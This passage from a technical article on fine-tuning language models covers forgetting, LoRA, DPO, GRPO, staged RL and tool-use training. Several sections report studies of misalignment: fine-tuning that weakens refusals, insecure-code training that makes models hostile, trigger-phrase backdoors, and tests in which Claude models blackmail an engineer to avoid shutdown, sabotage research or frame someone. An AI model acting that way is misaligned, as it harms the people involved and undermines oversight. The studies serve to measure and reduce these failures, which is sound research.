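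The LoRA model in the top row had also learned less. At rank 64, LoRA solved 41.7% of a set of programming problems after four epochs, while full fine-tuning peaked at 49.7%. But at rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on those problems and still forgot less. For maths questions, full fine-tuning gave a slightly better tradeoff between learning and forgetting.

Two experiments with older, smaller models also mostly favour LoRA. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA models forgot less than fully fine-tuned models with equal accuracy on the new task. At high learning rates, however, LoRA could forget more. The researchers linked this to "intruder dimensions", strong new directions in the weight matrices that resemble none of the original ones. Shrinking these directions after training reduced forgetting without hurting performance on the new task.

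*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training BERT, a small language model from 2018, on several tasks in turn. Over five runs, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. Although LoRA reduced forgetting, its average accuracy at the end was lower, at 59.5% compared with 64.5% for full fine-tuning.

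Liu and colleagues dispute that LoRA has any inherent advantage. They repeated the comparison with many learning rates and with checkpoints from different points in training. For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Biderman and colleagues had chosen each method's learning rate only for performance on the new task, and a lower rate would have made full fine-tuning forget less. When Liu and colleagues chose rates the same way, they got the same result as Biderman and colleagues.

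Their test on Llama 2 7B covered only maths, where Biderman and colleagues had already found a small advantage for full fine-tuning. They tested programming only on GPT-2 small, a much weaker model, so it is still unclear whether LoRA protects a larger model better when it learns to code. The lesson about learning rates is more certain. A developer who chooses the rate by looking only at the new task will probably cause needless forgetting.

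The optimiser, the algorithm that turns the loss into changes to the weights, also affected how much models forgot. Liu and colleagues pretrained one GPT-2 model with AdamW and another with Muon, a newer algorithm. Each forgot less for the same amount of learning when SFT used the same optimiser as its pretraining. They argue that an optimiser leaves a model with a characteristic pattern of activations, and that later updates from the same optimiser fit this pattern better. Poolside used Muon in every stage of training its Laguna coding models, including SFT, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*.

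### Mixing in general data

Developers can also put the old abilities back into the loss by adding general examples to the specialised ones. A simplified calculation shows why even a modest share can help. Let λ be the share of general data, g the pull of the new task on one weight, and h the curvature of the general loss for that weight. The weight stops moving when the two pulls balance:

```
(1 − λ) · g = λ · h · Δ      so      Δ = (1 − λ) · g / (λ · h)
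```

With g = 1 and 20% general data, a weight with a curvature of 100 moves by 0.04, while one with a curvature of 1 can move by 4. The general data strongly limits changes to the weights that most affect its loss and barely limits changes to the others. With 5% general data, the first weight moves by 0.19, almost five times as far. With none, it keeps moving until the new task's pull on it falls to zero. Real weights interact and g changes during training, so a developer can't use this calculation to choose a share.

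Agent-only training is the extreme case of λ = 0, and large projects avoid it. Even Laguna's SFT mix, which was mostly agent trajectories, drew about 22% of its tokens from other data. In *ZGCM-1*, nearly all the SFT examples were something other than agent trajectories. The ZGCM-1 team took similar care during midtraining, keeping about 181 billion tokens of sequences no longer than 16,000 tokens when it extended the maximum sequence length from 16,000 to 64,000.

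The added data protects only the abilities it exercises. General chat data may preserve a model's tone while its maths gets worse, and neither chat nor maths data necessarily preserves refusals. Other remedies, such as penalising changes in the model's predictions, as Kaplan and colleagues did, or training the model on its own successful attempts, don't need old data. RL, which also trains on the model's own outputs, tends to cause less forgetting than SFT.

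### Refusals after harmless training

A model's willingness to refuse harmful requests can come largely from SFT. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only Gemini's usual SFT. It then compared them with the production versions, which had also gone through RL and other training. The two kinds of model behaved very similarly on tests of unsafe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests that looked harmful, and cheating on a programming task. The team had not expected this result and doesn't extend it to other model families.

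SFT can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but further SFT can weaken those refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned assistants that already refused harmful requests on ordinary instruction data. Llama 2 7B Chat originally gave harmful answers to almost none of their 330 test requests, but after training on the Alpaca instructions it gave them to about 16%. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

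Training on agent tasks can also weaken refusals. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), Hahm, Min and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless web-browsing and programming tasks, and the models became more likely to carry out harmful tasks and less likely to refuse them. Their remedy requires no retraining. A program searches for a short text that steers the model towards refusing harmful requests without impairing its work on harmless ones, then places it at the start of the agent's responses.

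Refusals likely weaken for the same reason that models call tools too often. The model may learn to start every response the way the training responses start, by helping or calling a tool, even when it should refuse. If so, the safety examples should resemble the agent's real work, listing tools and including harmful requests. Otherwise the model may refuse in conversation but comply when it has tools. As with BFCL's irrelevance tests, a developer also needs to test the opposite case, which is whether the model still helps with harmless requests that look harmful.

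### How insecure code changed a model's character

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The resulting model gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so about 20% of the time on a set of questions chosen to elicit such answers, while the original GPT-4o never did.

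Qureshi's introduction to an interview with Owain Evans, who leads the team, lists some responses the team's models gave after small changes to their training data. One model suggested that a user try stealing cargo from ships, and another added Hitler's cabinet to the guest list for a historical dinner party. Evans worries that with a billion people using a chatbot every month, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of such behaviour would affect a great many of them.

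The controls narrow down the cause:

| Training examples | Behaviour outside coding |
|---|---|
| Flawed code that the user didn't ask for | Often hostile or harmful |
| Secure code | Little or no change |
| Flawed code that the user requests for a security class | Little or no change |
| Flawed code only when a trigger phrase appears | Hostile or harmful mainly when the phrase appears |

The comparison with the security class is the most informative because the assistant's code is equally flawed there, so practice in writing bad code can't explain the change. Forgetting can't explain it either, since training on secure code also changes the weights. The two cases differ in what the code implies about the assistant that wrote it.

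One explanation treats SFT as a choice among characters the model learned to imitate in pretraining. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* sets out this theory, mainly to explain why assistants seem human-like even where developers haven't tried to make them so. On this view, training raises the probability of whatever kind of assistant would have produced the examples. In a simple version with two characters and N independent examples:

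```
odds of a malicious assistant after training
  = odds before × (P(example | malicious) / P(example | ordinary))^N
```

If a malicious assistant is just 1% likelier than a benign one to write each flawed program, about 1,400 examples multiply the odds that the assistant is malicious by a million. When the user has asked for flawed code, both assistants would supply it, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. This matches the controls. But the formula also predicts that the model is almost certainly malicious after 6,000 examples, far from the observed 20%, so it is better as an analogy than as a description of training.

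OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found directions in the model's activations that correspond to particular characters. One, linked to toxic characters, strongly influenced the harmful behaviour. Further SFT on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model. Because so little data could reverse the change, it seems more likely that the model had switched between characters it already had than that it had learned how to be malicious.

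### Traits from the teacher

A teacher model's traits can also spread to its student unintentionally. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied three odd behaviors in Gemini models that had gone through only SFT: expressing negative emotions, confusion about the date and, in one highly contrived test, blackmail. Deleting the training examples that show such a behavior often works surprisingly poorly as a remedy.

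Engels and Nanda traced the date confusion and the blackmail mostly to the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with another model's removed the trait, while deleting the prompts did not. After deletion, the student still trains on the rest of the teacher's data, which apparently is enough to pass on the trait. Replacing the answers also gives the student a different behaviour to learn on the same prompts. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the remaining data carry the date confusion and the blackmail. The negative emotions depended less on the teacher.

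Filtering trajectories for correct calls therefore does little to keep out a teacher's unwanted habits. Trying a second teacher on some of the tasks would test for such habits more directly.

### Advice that changed the model's own conduct

Anthropic tried to make use of this kind of spread. Its Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests in which they worked as agents with tools. In one, a model learns that its developers are about to shut it down and can blackmail an engineer to prevent this. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of examples and measured how often it took the harmful option. The rates are averages over three tests, on blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

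| Training data | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, with good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, with better reasons for the conduct | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of these cases with better reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice without a final rewrite | – | 19% |

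The 15% is surprising because the assistant turned down a temptation much like the one in the tests in every transcript, yet training on roughly 10,000 of them removed only a third of the harmful choices. To get better reasons, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the training responses, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules. They then deleted the instructions from the examples. The assistant now often explained why the harmful option was wrong, whereas before it might have passed over that option without explanation.

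In the advice examples, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant only discusses the problem. Training on these examples improved the model's own conduct as an agent as much as training on 28 times as many tokens of test-like cases did. The improvement depended largely on the last step of making each example, in which Claude rewrote the response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewrite, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

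The two approaches differed most outside the three tests. Training on test-like cases did not reduce misconduct in Anthropic's broader automated audits, which cover many other situations. The model trained on advice did best overall in those audits. Results from a released model give some further support. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like cases, almost never chose blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on cases like the test can therefore improve the test result while leaving much of the problem in place.

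Kutasov and colleagues think the original misconduct came from a gap in the safety training, not from anything that encouraged it. Nearly all of that training used conversations without tools, which had been enough for chatbots but not for agents. In a separate RL experiment, they added tool schemas and more varied instructions to conversations about harmful requests. The model never needed the tools, but its conduct in the agent tests improved faster. This supports including tool schemas in safety examples for agents, though the gain was small.

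Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories in which AI systems behave well, before any chat examples. With a large enough collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was about blackmail. The model learned the constitution's content better from documents than from chat examples. They suggest that chat data with unfamiliar content may teach the assistant to make things up, much as training on unknown facts did in earlier experiments.

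These results come from one company's models and tests, and the datasets differ in more than one respect. Other projects have since had both successes and failures. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* reports that, after Gemini 3 Flash was midtrained on documents describing chosen traits, chat examples gave it those traits, which also appeared outside the training setting. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark not used in the search, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

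Anthropic's experience with its own models has been less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the work on advice, where most of the datasets Kutasov and colleagues tried also had narrow or weak effects. Chen and colleagues' agents likewise kept the best of many attempts. Broad improvement seems possible, but a developer can't infer it from a good score on the training task.

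### Which examples spread

How closely training examples resemble a new situation is a poor guide to how the training will affect behavior there. Flawed code has nothing to do with dinner parties, and advice to a user resembles the blackmail test less than the test-like cases do. It may matter more whether something in a training example's input is enough to explain its output.

When a user requests flawed code for a class, the request explains the flaw, and the model only has to learn to comply. If the examples contain a trigger phrase, the model can tie the behaviour to that phrase. In Anthropic's test-like cases, the model can recognise the temptation and learn to hold back whenever it sees that type of situation. When nobody requested the flawed code, nothing in the input explains the flaw. The model can fit those examples by changing its general picture of the assistant, which also affects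 its answers about other things.

Including reasons in the training responses seems to have a similar effect. If a response explains why deception would be wrong, rather than just declining to falsify a record, it also makes the model more likely to produce reasoning that applies to blackmail. The advice examples also had a recognisable cue, because a user was always asking for help, but their effect still spread to other situations once the reasons were good enough.

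No experiment has tested this account across all of these cases, but it suggests checking whether the input explains why an agent in the tool-use data skips a confirmation. The user may have already given one, for example. If the input shows no reason, the examples may teach the model something broader than skipping confirmations, even when every call succeeds.

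## Why supervised fine-tuning comes before preference tuning and reinforcement learning

Preference tuning and RL mainly adjust the probabilities of responses the model can already produce. If a base model almost never writes a valid tool call, these methods have few valid calls to reinforce, so developers usually start with SFT. SFT trains the model to copy its examples, including their mistakes and unintended patterns, so most developers follow it with training that also shows the model what to avoid.

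### The three steps of InstructGPT

The usual order goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its base model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps, for which they hired about 40 contractors:

| Step | Prompts | What the contractors supplied |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | about 13,000 | A written response to each prompt |
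| Reward model | about 33,000 | A ranking of four to nine responses |
| RL | about 31,000 | Nothing |

A ranking of four responses gives 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. OpenAI trained the reward model to score the preferred response in each pair higher. In the last step, the model wrote its own responses, and the RL algorithm PPO made high-scoring ones more likely.

Both later steps depended on the SFT model. It wrote most of the responses that the contractors ranked, and its weights were the starting point for the reward model and for RL. It also served as an anchor during RL:

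```
reward used in RL = reward model's score − β · ln(p / p_SFT)
```

Here p and p_SFT are the probabilities that the current model and the SFT model assign to the response, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. The reward model learned mostly from responses like the SFT model's, so its scores become unreliable for very different text. Without the penalty, RL might train the model to produce responses that score highly but that people dislike.

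Fine-tuning GPT-3 on thirteen thousand demonstrations first taught it to answer prompts, so the contractors' rankings could then separate good answers from better ones. If the contractors had ranked GPT-3's raw continuations instead, many of their rankings would probably have separated answers from text that wasn't an answer.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to the SFT model in 73%. RL therefore improved the model considerably, but the SFT model was already strong. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0, both instruction collections from 2021. The contractors preferred these models to the SFT model, which was trained on 13,000 demonstrations, in only 30% and 27% of comparisons. The test used requests from OpenAI's customers, who mostly wanted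 text written or ideas suggested, whereas FLAN and T0 consist largely of tasks that are easy to grade. As with the small tool-use sets described earlier, the demonstrations matched the test closely enough to make up for their much smaller number.

### DPO measures change from a reference model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and RL. They started from the same goal as InstructGPT, a high reward with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The model that best meets this goal has a known form:

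```
p_best(response) ∝ p_ref(response) · e^(reward / β)
```

Read in the other direction, this formula gives the reward implied by any change in a response's probability. Rafailov and colleagues put this implied reward into the loss used to train reward models, and the result is the DPO loss for one pair:

```
loss = −ln σ(β · (a − b)),   where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

a = ln(p / p_ref) for the preferred response
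b = ln(p / p_ref) for the rejected response
```

At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference, so a and b are both 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then makes the preferred response about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference, so that a = 2, and the rejected response about a twentieth as likely, so that b = −3. With β = 0.1, the quantity in brackets is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.62, the loss is about 0.47. The pair's weight in the update is proportional to 1 − σ, which has dropped from 0.50 to 0.38, so pairs lose influence as the model learns to separate them. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, training could cause the model's output to degenerate.

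The loss depends only on the difference between a and b. Values of −1 and −6 would give the same 0.47, although both responses would be less likely than before. DPO therefore doesn't reliably make a good response likely.

In the worked pair, the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. Suppose the preferred response is a valid tool call and the rejected one is a made-up answer. If SFT has left the odds at 1 to 10, this increase brings them to about 15 to 1. A base model that starts at 1 to a million reaches only about 1 to 6,800, so it still writes the made-up answer almost every time.

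Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model as the reference model whenever it is available, because it usually generated the responses in the preference data. When it isn't available, they first train a reference model to reproduce the preferred responses. This is also SFT, so supervised fine-tuning still comes before preference tuning.

### Why RL needs some early successes

GRPO, the RL method in most recent open recipes, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a model for mathematics. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO makes several attempts at the same prompt instead, and compares each attempt's reward r with the group's average:

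```
advantage = (r − average reward in the group)
            / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)
```

Training then makes every token of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Clipping limits the size of each change, which keeps the updates stable. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58.

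If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is 0. The group has used as much computation as any other and taught the model nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed. How often a group is useful therefore depends on the model's success rate:

| Success rate per attempt | All eight fail | Group has mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 92% | 8% |
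| 30% | 6% | 94% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 98% |

The top and bottom rows correspond to the earlier ten-call task, for a model that gets 50% of its calls right and one that gets 95% right. If SFT raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 95%, the model can learn from nearly all groups during RL instead of fewer than 1% of them.

Larger groups of attempts make a success more likely but take more computing power. Yang and colleagues made 64 attempts at each software-engineering task for *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, but a model with a 1% success rate would still fail all 64 about half the time. Generating attempts also takes most of the computing power in RL. For the smaller reasoning model in *Olmo 3*, Ettinger and colleagues used about 14 times as much computing power to generate attempts as to update the weights.

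Developers therefore filter their prompts. Ettinger and colleagues dropped every group whose rewards were identical and kept sampling until the batch was full. For the smaller reasoning model, they also made eight attempts at each prompt before RL and removed the prompts the model solved more than 62.5% of the time. Chang and colleagues, who developed Rufus-Air, removed prompts the model always solved and, in most stages, those it never solved. Yang and colleagues removed the software tasks their model always solved and 90% of those it never solved. Filtering saves computation, but the tasks too hard for RL may be the ones the developer wants the model to learn. SFT on a teacher's solutions can make some of them easy enough for RL.

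SFT also trains the model to write its output in a format that the program assigning the reward can read. If the program looks for the final answer in a box or the tool call between two tags, a correct response in another format may receive no reward.

InstructGPT used the SFT model as a reference and penalized the model for moving away from it during RL, but this role has become less important. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the penalty, and Yang and colleagues kept a small one only in the RL stage that trains on human preferences, to preserve the model's other abilities.

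### Olmo 3, stage by stage

*Olmo 3* gives scores after each stage, which makes it possible to see what each one added. For the assistant version, Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.15 million prompts in SFT, 260,000 in DPO and 172,000 in RL. The SFT data included the 227,579 tool-use prompts described earlier, while the DPO and RL sets had no dedicated tool-use prompts. These are the results for the model with seven billion weights:

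| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 48.9 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| SimpleQA, with web search | 74.2 | 79.8 | 79.3 |
| LitQA2, with a search of scientific papers | 38.0 | 43.3 | 38.2 |
| AlpacaEval | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |

The model's ability to write correct tool calls, as measured by BFCL, came almost entirely from SFT and earlier training. The two stages after SFT added less than one point. Qwen3 8B scored 60.2, so the model had plenty of room to improve, and the small gain is more likely due to the lack of tool-use data in those stages than to a ceiling.

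Each stage after supervised fine-tuning helped most with what its data covered. Scores on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers to everyday requests, nearly doubled after preference tuning with DPO. Scores on IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys exact instructions such as a word limit, improved mainly during RL, which rewarded obeying such instructions. MATH scores improved in both stages.

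SimpleQA is a partial exception. Without tools, the finished model answered only 3.3% of the questions correctly, so nearly all of its score came from searching. DPO raised its score with search by 5.6 points without dedicated tool-use data. The model may have become better at choosing search terms, reading the results or stating the answer, which all depend on general skill as well as the call format. The apparent rise and fall on LitQA2 is weaker evidence. Ettinger and colleagues averaged three runs, but the test has only 75 questions, so a 5-point change is about four questions.

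The larger model, with 32 billion weights, shows much the same pattern. Its BFCL score rose from 57.0 to 58.6 and then 58.8, while its AlpacaEval score rose from 42.2 to 69.7 and then fell to 59.8. RL continued to help with maths, raising the model's score on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 23.3 to 57.9. Its LitQA2 score rose at each stage, which is another reason not to read much into the smaller model's decline.

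### When more imitation makes a model worse

Ettinger and colleagues also tested whether more SFT could replace DPO. They started with a development version of their seven-billion-weight reasoning model, which had already been through SFT, and a set of response pairs. In each pair, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one.

| Model | Average of ten tests |
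|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, source of the preferred responses | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, source of the rejected responses | 35.1 |
| Olmo reasoning model after SFT | 70.3 |
| The same model after more SFT on the preferred responses | 64.5 |
| The same model after DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

More SFT lowered all ten scores, although the teacher was 13 points better than the student. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the new responses were weaker than the ones the model had already trained on. SFT raises the probability of every kept token, whatever its quality, so the model also moves towards the teacher's weaker reasoning and away from the better examples it had learned.

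DPO uses the same responses but makes the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely, so habits that both share should largely cancel out. The remaining difference between a strong model's reasoning and a weak one's can point towards better reasoning even when the preferred response isn't worth copying in full. This explanation fits the results, though the experiment doesn't test it directly. DPO also lowered three of the ten scores, including IFEval, which fell by 4.5 points.

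The size of the difference between the preferred and rejected responses mattered in preparing data for the assistant version too. Ettinger and colleagues first tried to improve an older preference set by using newer, stronger models to write the responses and a better judge to rank them. The average score was 55.4, against 55.5 for the old set. They think both responses in a pair had become too good for the contrast to teach anything. When they included responses from weak models and always used the worst response as the rejected one, the average rose to 57.4. Adding pairs from a large and a small Qwen model raised it to 60.4.

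AlpacaEval scores peaked at roughly 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs and then levelled off or fell, while scores on a mathematics competition were still rising at that point. Ettinger and colleagues therefore treated the size of the preference set as a setting to tune.

They also tried leaving DPO out. The table shows the average for their reasoning model, again with seven billion weights:

| Stages | Average |
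|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT and RL | 71.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, DPO and RL | 74.1 |

All three stages together did best, but the gaps are small and each result comes from a single run of 1,000 RL steps. One plausible reason for the benefit is that GRPO can only reinforce a solution that appears in the group of sampled attempts, and after DPO the model was more likely to solve a competition problem at least once in up to 32 attempts (see the table of success rates).

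### R1-Zero and the return of SFT

The best-known attempt to skip SFT is R1-Zero, from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its developers applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights. They suspected that human examples would restrict how the model reasons, partly because people often leave out the steps where they check their work. In the prompt, they asked only for reasoning between one pair of tags and an answer between another. The reward was the sum of a score for the answer and a score for the format.

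The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It wrote longer and longer solutions and began to pause, reconsider and try other approaches without SFT examples of this behavior. Training took 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, about 5.3 million in total.

The starting score helps explain why this worked. R1-Zero used groups of 16 attempts per question. If every question had a 15.6% chance of success, all 16 attempts would fail only about 7% of the time. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the true share of failed groups was probably higher, but the base model clearly solved enough problems for RL to start. Although R1-Zero skipped SFT, its base model had already learned from worked solutions in its pretraining text, which contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

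R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and answering open questions. For R1, the developers returned to the base model and began with SFT on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. They then used RL, including a reward for staying in one language, followed by a second round of SFT and a second round of RL. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that the second SFT set contained about 600,000 reasoning examples, selected from the model's correct answers, and about 200,000 other examples.

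| Test | R1-Zero | First SFT | First RL | Second SFT | Second RL (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, a Chinese maths competition | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |

In the first SFT column, a few thousand examples raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6 to 59.0, about 70% of the improvement that R1-Zero needed millions of attempts to reach. *DeepSeek-R1* also describes training other models on reasoning that R1-Zero had learned, so the examples may have benefited from the earlier RL run, which would make the comparison somewhat too favorable to SFT.

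R1 scored far higher than R1-Zero on following instructions and everyday requests, and about the same on AIME, but it stayed 9 points behind on CNMO. The developers' worry that examples can restrict a model's reasoning may therefore have been partly right, though the reward for using one language also slightly lowered performance.

R1-Zero provides little evidence about whether an agent can do without SFT. Its training and tests involved no tool calls, and the developers list the inability to use tools among R1's limitations. Mathematical text is common on the web, so a base model has already learned something about how to write a solution. But its training data contains far fewer records of an agent calling a particular company's functions and waiting for the results, unless somebody added them on purpose.

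### Agent data before SFT

Developers increasingly add such records during midtraining. Several of the coding models mentioned at the beginning trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of agent-related material before SFT, while Rufus-Air's whole SFT set has 27 billion trained tokens. The midtraining experiments in *Youtu-LLM* added agent trajectories with the same loss and the same kind of mask as SFT, so the two stages differ partly in scale and in how much ordinary text the mixture contains.

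Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and written reasoning into Olmo 3's midtraining, and one of their experiments shows why it matters that this data comes before RL. They took two early base models with different midtraining data and trained both on maths with RL, without SFT. The model that had seen too little written reasoning kept producing short solutions and didn't learn to check its answers or go back and try again. RL made checking and retrying more common only where midtraining had already introduced them.

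The same experiments suggest why SFT is still needed after midtraining. When Ettinger and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model, plain prompts worked much better than the templates used for finished assistants, because the midtraining data contained almost none of the templates' special markers. A tool-calling agent needs an agreed format. Midtraining on agent data may supply much of the skill and raise the success rate for RL, but a short round of SFT is still the simplest way to teach the exact format.

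It is less clear how developers should divide a fixed collection of trajectories between the two stages. The experiments above added or changed midtraining data, but none moved the same trajectories from SFT to midtraining and compared the resulting agents.

### Longer sequences of stages

Recent recipes often split RL into several stages. Rufus-Air has eight stages in all, each starting from the model the previous one produced. Chang and colleagues measured each later stage mainly on the skills it was meant to improve:

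| Stage after SFT | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPQA, hard science questions | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instruction following | IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| General agent | τ²-bench, retail | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Coding agent | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Search agent | BrowseComp | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| Human preferences | Arena-Hard, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |

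The order runs from basic skills to advanced ones, and roughly from rewards that are hard to cheat to ones that are easier. A maths answer is either right or wrong, but a model that judges creative writing may have weaknesses that RL can exploit. Putting the judge's reward last limits how long the model trains against it. *DeepSeek-R1* took a similar precaution by using preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage.

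Chang and colleagues argue that SFT should provide broad abilities for RL to refine, which makes it much more than a warm-up. Their coding results fit this view. The model solved 65.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified before the coding-agent stage, which added only 2.2 points. The official assistant made from the same base model solved 50.6%. SFT on about 549,000 coding-agent examples probably accounts for much of the lead, though four other stages came between SFT and the coding-agent stage.

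Training in this order doesn't protect what the model learned in earlier stages, because every stage changes the same weights. By the end of training, the SWE-bench Verified score was back at 65.6%. Of the stages measured, the AIME 2025 score was highest after SFT, at 90.8%, and the reasoning stage lowered it to 88.0%.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* also starts with SFT but orders the later stages differently. Instruction following comes first, then a mixed stage that includes tool calling, then distillation, human preferences, long inputs, competitive programming and software engineering. Yang and colleagues put instruction following before human preferences because training on instruction following can make answers less appealing to people, while training on preferences does little damage to instruction following. They used a different order for the previous model and think the best order depends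 on how the SFT model behaves.

About 30% of the mixed stage was tool calling. The stage ran for about 70 steps, with 128 prompts per step and 16 attempts per prompt, so tool calling made up roughly 2,700 prompts and 43,000 attempts. The SFT set had 822,000 examples of conversations with tools, so most of the model's tool-use training in this recipe came from SFT.

The distillation stage deals with abilities that earlier stages have weakened. The model writes its own responses, and a teacher then scores every token:

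```
advantage of a token = ln p_teacher − ln p_student
```

Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely otherwise. Unlike GRPO, this method gives the model something to learn from even when every attempt fails. In a test on maths alone, it raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, while GRPO reached 91.0 after 25.

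The teachers were earlier versions of the same model, each chosen for its strength in one area. Yang and colleagues used the original SFT model as the maths teacher.

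## Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning for tool use

A developer who has requests paired with correct tool calls can train the model to copy the calls (SFT) or score the model's own attempts against them (RL). Several papers from 2025 found RL clearly better, especially on unfamiliar tasks. A larger comparison from September 2026 found SFT better on familiar tasks and RL slightly better on the rest. Nearly all of these experiments start from finished assistants, so they compare ways of improving a model that has already been through SFT.

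### When the rules change

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a model under one rule and tested it under another. In their card game, the model has to combine four cards into an expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model chose between compass directions in training and between directions such as "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. Chu and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 Vision 11B a first round of SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal computing power:

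| Test under the new rule | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text, correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images, correct steps | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% probably happened because the model learned to ignore the stated rule, not because it forgot how to navigate. Every training example used compass directions, so the model could ignore the rule without raising its loss, just as it could ignore a schema if every example offered the same weather function. This shortcut wouldn't work on a tool-use set with thousands of functions. The result is therefore stronger evidence against narrow training sets than against SFT in general. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also explains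 the gap between the two methods in terms of the data, and proposes filtering SFT examples to narrow it.

But the RL model was also trained on only one rule, and it still improved under the other. Part of the reason may be that it could try again after a checking program marked an answer wrong. RL raised the card-game score under the new rule by 5.99 points with ten checking steps, but by only 0.48 points with one.

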